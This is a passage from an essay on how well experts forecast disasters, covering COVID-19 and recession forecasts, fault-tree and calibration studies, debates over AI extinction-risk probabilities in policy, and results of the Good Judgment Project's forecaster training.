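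Okamura was an expert, though, and so were the engineers who argued against launching *Challenger* the night before it flew. In both cases experts saw the danger, and the people in charge overrode or ignored them. These cases are good evidence that organisations ignore warnings, but they don't show that experts fail to give them. Perrow's argument applies more directly to forecasts, because nobody can put a probability on a combination of faults that nobody has thought of.

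### What experts expected of COVID-19 in April 2020

In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter describe a survey of 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public. Nearly all of them answered between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians and mathematical modellers, but they included 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists. Everyone gave a best guess for each of four quantities at the end of the year, and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer.

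| Quantity at the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range contained it | Public whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

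If the experts had been well calibrated, about 75% of their ranges, or three of each expert's four, would have contained the outcome. On average, only 1.8 did. The public did much worse, and even the quarter who scored best on a numeracy test averaged 0.7. In early May, about a month after the survey, the official British death toll passed the experts' median estimate for the whole year.

The experts underestimated how many people would die. But they thought the virus was more than twice as deadly worldwide as it turned out to be, so they weren't complacent about everything. The public thought the virus was far deadlier than it was and that hardly anyone would catch it.

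The four questions all concern one epidemic, so they are not independent tests. Recchia and colleagues calculated the number of infections by dividing deaths by an estimated fatality rate, so an expert who underestimated deaths was likely to underestimate infections too. They also asked for the best guess before the range, which tends to make ranges narrower. They recruited the experts through social media, so the group may not resemble the scientists who advised the government.

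A bigger problem is that researchers ran this survey because a severe epidemic was under way. Experts underestimated that epidemic, but they overestimated Ebola in 2014. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published Ebola forecasts from that outbreak, in which only 37% of the predicted death tolls were within 50% of the true figure. Of seven forecasts described as best cases, four were too high. Forecasters were too sure of themselves in both epidemics.

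In a survey in mid-March 2020, American infectious-disease modellers underestimated how many COVID-19 cases would be reported over the next two weeks, but they did foresee a disaster. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes this survey and others in a series that began that February. The 18 modellers forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. Their combined 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500, but the actual number was 139,061, higher than the largest figure that 15 of the 18 had thought plausible. The forecasts may have been too low partly because testing was expanding so quickly. Their 80% range for American deaths by the end of the year was 195,000 to 1.2 million, and about 380,000 people died.

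### Five recessions out of 153

Recessions are common enough to give a much larger sample. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted any calendar year in which output fell as a recession and found 153 in 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 12%. In April of the year before, the average private forecast showed output falling in only five of the 153. It also showed eight recessions that did not happen. The International Monetary Fund did about as well, with six recessions correctly forecast and 14 false alarms.

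Economists could produce 148 misses and eight false alarms without being complacent, because these are forecasts of average growth and don't include a probability of recession. Suppose an economy grows by 3% in a normal year and shrinks by 3% in a recession. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance of recession should then forecast growth of 0.6 × 3% − 0.4 × 3%, or 0.6%. If the recession comes, An and colleagues count that forecast as a miss, even though the forecaster thought a recession more than three times as likely as usual. On these numbers, a forecaster will predict a fall in output only if they think a recession is more likely than not, and a year ahead there is rarely enough evidence for that.

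Private forecasters' rare warnings of recession still deserved attention. Of the 13 recessions they predicted in April of the year before, five happened, or 38%, which is about three times the base rate. Their forecasts of growth were almost no reassurance, because a recession followed 11% of the time, hardly less than the base rate.

They were also slow to react once a recession was close. In April of the recession year itself, the average forecast was still for growth in 69 of the 153 cases. If forecasters took in all news immediately, their revisions would be unpredictable, because any predictable change would already be in the forecast. An and colleagues found that revisions were partly predictable. When forecasters cut their estimate by one percentage point between October and April, they typically cut about another third of a point by the next October. This pattern mostly disappeared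 in recession years, when forecasters revised faster, though still not fast enough.

Economists missed strong booms too. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. This suggests that they stay too close to normal in both directions rather than being too optimistic. (Forecasters have also often underestimated progress in AI, another sharp break from trend.) An and colleagues suggest that reputation may be one reason, since an economist may lose more by wrongly predicting a recession than by missing one along with everyone else. If so, the incentives discourage alarm, whereas Simon and Landau-Taylor thought that alarm was rewarded.

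### Causes missing from the list

Psychologists have run laboratory tests of Perrow's worry about incomplete lists. They used fault trees, diagrams that divide the ways something can go wrong into branches. Engineers use them to design nuclear and chemical plants. In *Risk*, a guide for the US National Research Council, Fischhoff reproduces one for buried nuclear waste, with branches for meteorites, volcanoes and accidental drilling.

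Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they published two years earlier. They showed students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked them to divide 100 failures among the branches. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students who saw it put an average of 7.8 failures under "other". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The first group put an average of 46.8 failures under those three and "other" combined, so the second group should have put about 47 under "other". They put only about 16 there and assigned the other 31 or so to the causes still shown.

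Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In another experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. This second finding matters more for forecasts of disaster because it means leaving out causes can lower the estimate of total risk.

Some of the effect may be reasonable, because anyone who gets a list from a researcher may assume that it includes the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested trust in the list as one of three possible explanations. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports an experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not allow enough for what was missing. However, nobody has seen all the ways a new technology can fail,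 whereas a mechanic has at least seen ignition failures and could have remembered them.

### Learning from luck and learning from newspapers

People also underrate rare events when they learn about them from their own experience. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues offered students pairs of gambles. Some students read the odds, while others pressed two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing. In one pair, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The gamble was chosen by 72% of those who had sampled outcomes, compared with 36% of those who had read the odds.

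The students typically took about 15 samples, or about seven from each button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up 10% of the time, so many of them had no reason to fear the large loss. The difference shrinks when people take more samples, but even a whole career can be too short to include a rare disaster. An engineer who spends 30 years at a plant with a 1% annual risk of a serious accident has a 74% chance of never seeing one.

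Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the early 1960s. The residents tended to treat the largest flood they had recently experienced as the largest they needed to worry about. Earthquake insurance sales follow a similar pattern, rising sharply after an earthquake and falling as people forget it.

But people who learn about dangers from the news often make the opposite mistake. Slovic and colleagues found that students and members of a civic group overestimated deaths from rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes. They thought murder killed about as many Americans as strokes did, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. The two newspapers the researchers checked ran about three times as many articles about murder as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

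This may help explain why some experts seem complacent and others alarmist. A dam engineer learns mostly from dams that have held. A specialist in nuclear terrorism has never seen a case and must rely on scenarios, which can make an attack easy to imagine even if it is unlikely.

### Margins of error in physics

Physicists publish a margin of error with each measurement, and later measurements show whether the margin was wide enough. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986) uses this record to study overconfidence among experts with excellent data. One example is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. It was wrong by three standard deviations because he used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air, and nobody found the mistake for about 15 years.

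The American physicist Raymond Birge's estimate of the speed of light became less accurate when he used more evidence. In 1929 he recommended a value of 299,796 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. In 1941 he combined eight measurements, made by four different methods, and lowered it to 299,776, again plus or minus 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, which is within the margin of his first estimate but about 16 above his second. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, explains that Birge's margin was a "probable error", meaning the true value was as likely to lie outside it as inside. If errors followed a normal distribution, an error at least as large as Birge's in 1941 would have had a chance of about one in 180.

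The physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested to Birge that eight measurements could all be wrong in the same direction because experimenters look for faults in their equipment when their first results are far from the accepted value, and stop looking when the results come close to it. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* supports this explanation with another finding by Henrion and Fischhoff. Of the constants they examined, physicists had set their margins too narrow for all except a ratio that should have equalled one if everybody's instruments were correct. The results for that ratio were so close to one that the chance of such agreement was only one in 200.

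In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. If the published uncertainties were right and errors followed the bell curve, about 5% of pairs of measurements of a physical constant would differ by more than twice their combined uncertainty, and fewer than one in a million would differ by more than five times that uncertainty. The actual figures were 22% and about 8%. Measurements of Newton's gravitational constant, which are notoriously inconsistent, account for part of the excess. Six leading national laboratories came much closer to the bell curve when they measured standards of length, mass and electricity, so experts can get their margins of error nearly right in some kinds of work.

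Engineers have made similar errors with much less data. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. Because all seven were judging the same embankment, this is weaker evidence than seven separate failures would be. Recchia and colleagues summarise better evidence from a review of 27 studies, mostly of professionals judging questions in their own fields. In every study, when experts gave ranges they were 90% sure of, fewer than 90% of those ranges contained the truth. But another study they cite, of more than 3,500 forecasts by intelligence analysts, found that the analysts were underconfident.

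Forecasters who set their margins of error slightly too narrow can greatly underestimate the chance of a disaster. Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, argues that forecasters should allow for errors in their own estimates of error, which raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. Suppose flood heights follow a bell curve and a town floods when the river rises four standard deviations above its average. The chance of a flood is then about one in 32,000. Now suppose the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 20% larger or 20% smaller than the engineers think. The chance is about one in 2,300 if it is larger and almost zero if it is smaller. The average of the two is about one in 4,700, nearly seven times the original estimate.

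This calculation is behind the complaint that experts rely too much on a calm past. It applies to forecasters who treat their model as certain, and it can't show how much anyone else should raise an estimate. An expert who has already added a generous allowance for the unknown may have added too much.

### Hindsight and the forgotten warners

After a disaster, the warning signs look clearer than they did before. Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving students an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. He told others that the British had won and asked how likely each ending had been, given the rest of the account. They gave a British victory a 57% chance. When he told students that the Gurkhas had won, they gave that ending a 38% chance, compared with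 21% among students who didn't know the result. Anyone who now reads about Okamura's warning or the damaged seals on the shuttle also knows the outcome.

Clarke and Eddy also began with disasters that had happened and looked for people who had predicted them. If a thousand specialists each warn of a different disaster with a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them will be right and will seem to have had unusual foresight. To judge whether officials should have listened, we would need to know how many equally qualified people warned of disasters that never happened. Clarke and Eddy partly addressed this by applying their method to warnings of disasters that had not yet happened, including a pandemic, an asteroid strike and advanced AI. A pandemic came within three years. But there had been four flu pandemics in the previous hundred years, so another was likely sooner or later, and the list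 can't be scored fairly without dates and probabilities.

The recession data largely avoid this problem, because An and colleagues included every year for each country, not just the recession years. The COVID-19 survey does have the problem, but its experts stated their ranges in advance. They allowed a 25% chance that the answer to each question would fall outside their range, and it did for between 43% and 64% of them, depending on the question.

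A single disaster also does not prove that a forecast of 5% was a mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of 20 independent disasters and one of them happens. A critic who looks only at that one may prefer a rival who gave it 50%, because the evidence from that event alone favours the rival by ten to one. But if the rival also gave 50% to each of the other 19, the evidence from all 20 favours the first forecaster by about 20,000 to one.

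## The view that such probabilities should not guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments can get a good estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that such forecasts are a reasonable academic exercise and that companies may find them helpful. But they argue that a government owes people a reason when it restricts what they can do, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned the open release of AI models because of such a forecast, the people who lost out could fairly ask where the forecast came from.

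### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways that might justify such a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a model of how the event would come about, or the forecaster's own judgement.

A forecaster can often find past cases even for an event that looks unique. No country had left the euro when Greece seemed about to in 2015, but Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. People have compared extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps to judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, proposed the meeting of two peoples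 with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That may be a closer match, but it applies only once AI is more capable than people and acts independently of them, and much of the forecaster's task is to estimate how likely that is.

A model can replace past cases if scientists understand the mechanism well enough. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact it would take to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Some forecasters have estimated when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that method far less reliable than the asteroid calculation,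 and it wouldn't help anyone estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

The remaining basis for such probabilities is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. For example, one suggestion was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. The forecasters' estimates also differed enormously.

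Such probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the medians must be very wrong. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it isn't clear which mattered more, and experts' answers might vary less with such changes than the public's.

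### What a good record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor caution against relying on a forecaster's record when the forecaster can't explain a number, because skill may not carry over from one kind of question to another. They would not believe, for example, someone with a superb record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

They also argue that a good record is almost no evidence of how a forecaster handles tiny probabilities. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction from AI at 1% and another at one in a million, and the first has the better record. The first may have earned that record on everyday questions, where the chances are 20% or 60%, while overstating every remote risk by a factor of 10,000.

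Their thought experiment about a forecaster who never goes below 1% is meant to show how hard such a habit can be to detect. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this forecaster differs from a perfect one on only one event in a hundred. On those events, the forecaster's log score is worse by about 0.0025 on average, or about 0.000025 per forecast over the whole set. With the Brier score, the difference per forecast is about 0.0000003.

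Luck moves each forecaster's score by about 0.3 from one event to the next. Averaging over *N* forecasts divides that noise by the square root of *N*, so it takes more than a hundred million forecasts to bring the noise below the log-score difference of 0.000025, and about a trillion to bring it below the Brier difference. If the cautious forecaster never goes below a probability of ε, the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. Lowering that minimum from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number by 10,000 for the log score and by a million for the Brier score.

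A fairer test would ask both forecasters the same questions, all about remote risks. With a thousand questions about events whose true chance is below 1%, the better forecaster would come out ahead about 95% of the time. Gross exaggeration takes fewer questions to detect. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them will happen.

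So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate their case when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. But the 300 events would have to be things like local earthquakes and coups, and a forecaster who judges those well may still be very bad at judging extinction from AI. Their case depends much more on whether skill at judging such events carries over to extinction risks than on the arithmetic of scoring.

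### Older doubts about extremes and long horizons

Taleb, a former options trader, made a broader version of this argument in *The Black Swan* (2007). Adding the heaviest person alive to a group of a thousand people hardly changes their average weight. But the richest person alive would own nearly all the wealth in such a group, and a single war or epidemic can likewise kill more people than hundreds of smaller ones. Past data are a poor guide to quantities dominated by extremes, because most samples don't include the most extreme cases. Rarer events also leave less evidence about their probability. Taleb concluded that people should spend less effort on estimating the chance of an extreme event and more on limiting the harm it could do them.

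Extrapolating from past terrorist attacks can give very unreliable estimates of extinction risk. titotal took a study of more than 13,000 attacks, in which the chance of exceeding a given death toll fell in a regular way as the toll rose, and extended the trend to the whole human population. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction within 50 years, but titotal advises against taking the figure very seriously. The deadliest attack on record killed about 3,000 people, so the estimate assumes that the trend holds for tolls 2.7 million times larger. The trend's exponent, which determines how quickly the chance falls, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over time. Two forecasters who agreed on the chance of a 3,000-death attack but used exponents of 1.5 and 3 would differ on the chance of extinction by a factor of 2.7 million to the power of 1.5, or more than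 four billion.

Some scholars of world politics think that all long-range forecasting in their field is futile, because small accidents can have huge effects. In April 2001, five months before the attacks of 11 September, US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld sent President Bush a short paper by Linton Wells, a Pentagon official. It reviewed the twentieth century decade by decade and showed how often events had overturned strategists' assumptions. A British planner in 1900 would have been watching France, but by 1910 France was a friend and Germany the enemy. Wells was sure only that 2010 would look very little like what people expected, and he advised planning accordingly.

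Tetlock accepted a milder form of this view in *Superforecasting* (2015), where he and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence anyone could forecast anything beyond the very obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead. He has since tested that claim on 25-year forecasts.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Scientists who calculate the risk of a disaster can also make mistakes in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to allow for this. When a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, that is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Call the catastrophe *X* and the soundness of the argument *A*. The probability that people actually want is

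P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and would put the catastrophe at one in a thousand if it does. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

which is just over one in a million, or a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more impressive calculation makes little difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist, Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. If the report in the example had used that number instead of one in a billion, the total would still be one in a million.

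The chance of a serious flaw may even be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

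Ord and colleagues also describe a flaw in a safety argument for an American particle collider that opened in 2000. Before it opened, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. They put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The argument relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars we can see. Five years after the collider opened, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems.

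But when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, they got a risk below one in a trillion a year, even lower than the original. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula's result depends heavily on its last unknown, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Modesty can lead people to choose a large number for this. titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance that the one under Yellowstone will have a giant eruption within 50 years, because a lower number would sound overconfident. That guess is about 700 times the scientific estimate of roughly 1 in 14,000.

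Scientists can reduce the chance of relying on a flawed argument by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. The main study of possible black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three. First, any black hole should evaporate immediately. Second, if it didn't, it should also be unable to lose its electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous black holes on Earth. Third, even if both arguments failed, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still thought the collider needed further review.

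The formula weakens alarming arguments as well as reassuring ones, because it moves every estimate towards what the reader would believe without the argument. Suppose a reader would otherwise put the risk of a disaster at 5%. One argument implies that the risk is one in a million and another that it is 95%, and the reader thinks each has a 50% chance of being flawed. The reassuring argument then leaves a risk of about 2.5% and the alarming one a risk of 50%. Each moves the reader half as far as it would if it were certain to be sound. Arguments about extinction from AI are long, and most of their steps have never been tested, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would be far too low an estimate for either side. Being 99% sure of extinction, or putting the risk at one in a million, therefore requires far more confidence in the reasoning than it deserves.

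Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasters should allow for mistaken models, but see this as further support for their own view. They argue that no model can supply the probability that it is itself wrong, so any forecast that makes the allowance must be a guess. That is true of the overall probability of disaster, but Ord and colleagues mostly use the formula to work out what people would have to believe to accept a risk. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from a collider, and 6.5 billion people were alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. People can ask whether there is good reason to think the chance is that low without knowing the true figure.

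### Deciding without a number

Governments have to decide what to do about a risk whether or not they put a number on it. Suppose a restriction would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage. The restriction is worth the money if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it is acting as if the chance is lower or the restriction would not work. The philosopher Huw Price similarly writes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is just one of the options.

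The example also shows that a rough estimate can be good enough. Experts who say 1% and 10% disagree tenfold, but both estimates are above the 0.2% threshold. Officials may still use such estimates badly. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which is 75 times that threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer to the example than their doubts about probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody even knows whether the policies' effects would be good or bad. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might make a catastrophe more likely, because many applications would share the same weaknesses and few outsiders could study the models. Even a very high probability of disaster is no argument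 for a restriction that might as easily raise the risk as lower it.

But if the effects are that uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be sure that restrictions are a mistake. Their 2024 essay concluded that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of AI as Normal Technology replied that this was itself a confident claim about something they had said nobody could know. Narayanan and Kapoor also discussed only reasons forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world. They left out reasons forecasters might underestimate it because, in their view, those who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof.

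Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring a risk of extinction would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. He uses a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent, while an emergency room examines many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be as cautious about restricting AI as a court is about convicting someone, whereas Price wants governments to take warnings about AI as seriously as a hospital takes chest pain.

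Taleb distrusts probabilities of rare disasters at least as much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but this leads him to favour restrictions, which they oppose for the same reason. In 2014 he and four colleagues argued that if an action might cause irreversible ruin worldwide, those who propose it should have to show that it is safe. Doubt about the probabilities therefore can't by itself decide whether to impose restrictions.

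One objection to Price's rule is that a large enough imagined harm could justify banning anything. Ord and colleagues answer that an act like dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Price adds that the probabilities people give for disaster from AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider those probabilities baseless, so his answer will only persuade someone who already gives expert judgement some weight.

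### Policies that suit a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whether the risk is high or negligible. Their examples in *AI as Normal Technology* include early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory accident reporting and more technical expertise in government. People whose estimates of extinction risk differ a thousandfold could support all of these. If the risk is high, though, these policies may help somewhat but give far too little protection.

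Some decisions also have no option that suits everyone. Releasing powerful models openly helps people build defences and stops a few companies from controlling the technology, but it could make a superintelligent system impossible to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and doubt that compromise would work. They advise governments to promote open models and competition cautiously, and to be ready to change course. Their advice relies on AI being more likely to remain a normal technology than to escape human control, so they too need some view of the probabilities.

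Being ready to change course takes preparation. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under uncertainty, assumes that governments will need years to build the institutions to oversee very powerful AI, so they have to start before it exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) extend their case in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that the social effects of AI are harder to predict than its technical progress. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast in 2021 what AI would be like by 2026. They call his technical predictions eerily accurate but say his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. They conclude that governments should get better at reacting to surprises and stop relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

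In May 2026 they published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also with the Knight First Amendment Institute, in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary restrictions on companies. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification for any measure that responds to harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who didn't cause it or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also accept that AI could help attackers more than defenders for a while, putting hospitals, schools and power grids in real danger, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

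They expect restrictions to gain only a few months, because openly available models trail the best ones by about that long. They therefore think governments should put most of their effort into defences that work no matter who has the technology, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. This argument doesn't depend on the probability of extinction, but on a forecast that the gap will stay small, which anyone can check as new models come out.

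## The view that judgement can be trained, and the trials behind it

Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers think that forecasting is a skill people can learn. They tested this from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament run by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, in which five university teams competed to predict world events. Tetlock and Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. In the first year they recruited more than 2,000 volunteers and assigned them at random to different kinds of training and teamwork. Random assignment made it unlikely that a later gap in accuracy came from differences between the people.

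In *Superforecasting*, a magazine article with the same title as the book, Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) advise companies not to bother with questions that data already answer, such as how many of a life insurer's customers will die, or with questions that seem impossible. They say training helps with the questions in between. Catastrophic risks may well be among the seemingly impossible questions, so success on ordinary political questions doesn't show whether training would help with them.

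### Whether there is a skill to train

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that forecasters who did well on early questions tended to do well on later ones, which suggests that their accuracy was not mostly luck. The researchers followed 743 volunteers through the first two years. The volunteers chose from 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date, and answered 121 on average. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. On the remaining questions, the best group stayed more accurate than the worst by more than half a standard deviation.

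The volunteers were also much better than chance. Their average Brier score was 0.30, while someone who treated all the possible answers as equally likely would have scored 0.53. (The team used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, and so do all the tournament scores below.)

After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, into five elite teams. These were the first superforecasters. In the second year they pulled further ahead, whereas their scores should have slipped back towards the average if they had only been lucky. Some of that gain must have come from working with other good forecasters, but nobody can say how much, because no group of top performers was left to work alone for comparison.

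### The ten items of CHAMPS KNOW

The training took less than an hour. Forecasters took it online at the start of each tournament year and could review it at any time. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe how it changed in *Developing expert political judgment*. The first year had two rival courses. One covered probability, including base rates, averaging several estimates and common biases, and the other had forecasters practise imagining best and worst cases and questioning their assumptions, much as intelligence analysts already did in their own training. The team merged the two courses in the second year, and in the third settled on ten items whose initials spell CHAMPS KNOW.

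In the fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick the items they had used. The last two columns show how often they ticked each item and how accurate those forecasts were (lower scores are better).

| Item | Advice | Times ticked | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Compare with similar past cases | 580 | 0.17 |
| H | Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| A | Adjust the forecast when news justifies it | 1,239 | 0.44 |
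| M | Use mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| P | Do a post-mortem on earlier forecasts | 88 | 1.04 |
| S | Select the questions that deserve effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| K | Know the powerful players and what they want | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| N | Learn the norms and procedures of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| O | Consider other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| W | Allow for wildcards, accidents and "black swans" | 400 | 0.40 |

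Chang and colleagues illustrate the value of the first item with the American claim in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Only 8 of the world's 194 countries, about 4%, had or probably had nuclear weapons. Including chemical and biological weapons raised the figure to 13%, and looking only at the Middle East raised it to 17%. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so a careful analyst could reasonably have estimated a probability well above 17%. But the analysts behind the claim left no sign that they had considered base rates, and policymakers treated their conclusion as certain.

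The scores in the table are weak evidence about which advice works, because forecasters chose which boxes to tick. They probably ticked "compare" when a good comparison was available. Post-mortems have very poor scores because people hold them after bad forecasts. Forecasts with at least one box ticked even scored worse on average (0.42) than those with none (0.37). When Chang and colleagues tested all ten items together, only comparison with past cases was clearly associated with better accuracy. The item on wildcards, the closest the course came to covering catastrophes, made no detectable difference.

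### Four years of results

Trained forecasters beat untrained ones in every year of the tournament. These are the results for people who worked alone:

| Year | Untrained: number | Untrained: score | Trained: number | Trained: score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (probability course) | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 (scenario course) | 152 | 0.42 | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
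| 3 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues summarise the gain as 6% to 11%, though their own figures show 12% for the second year. The first-year gain amounts to cutting the typical gap between forecast and outcome from about 46 percentage points to 44. This improvement is small, but it took only an hour's work. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster can't know how every question will turn out.

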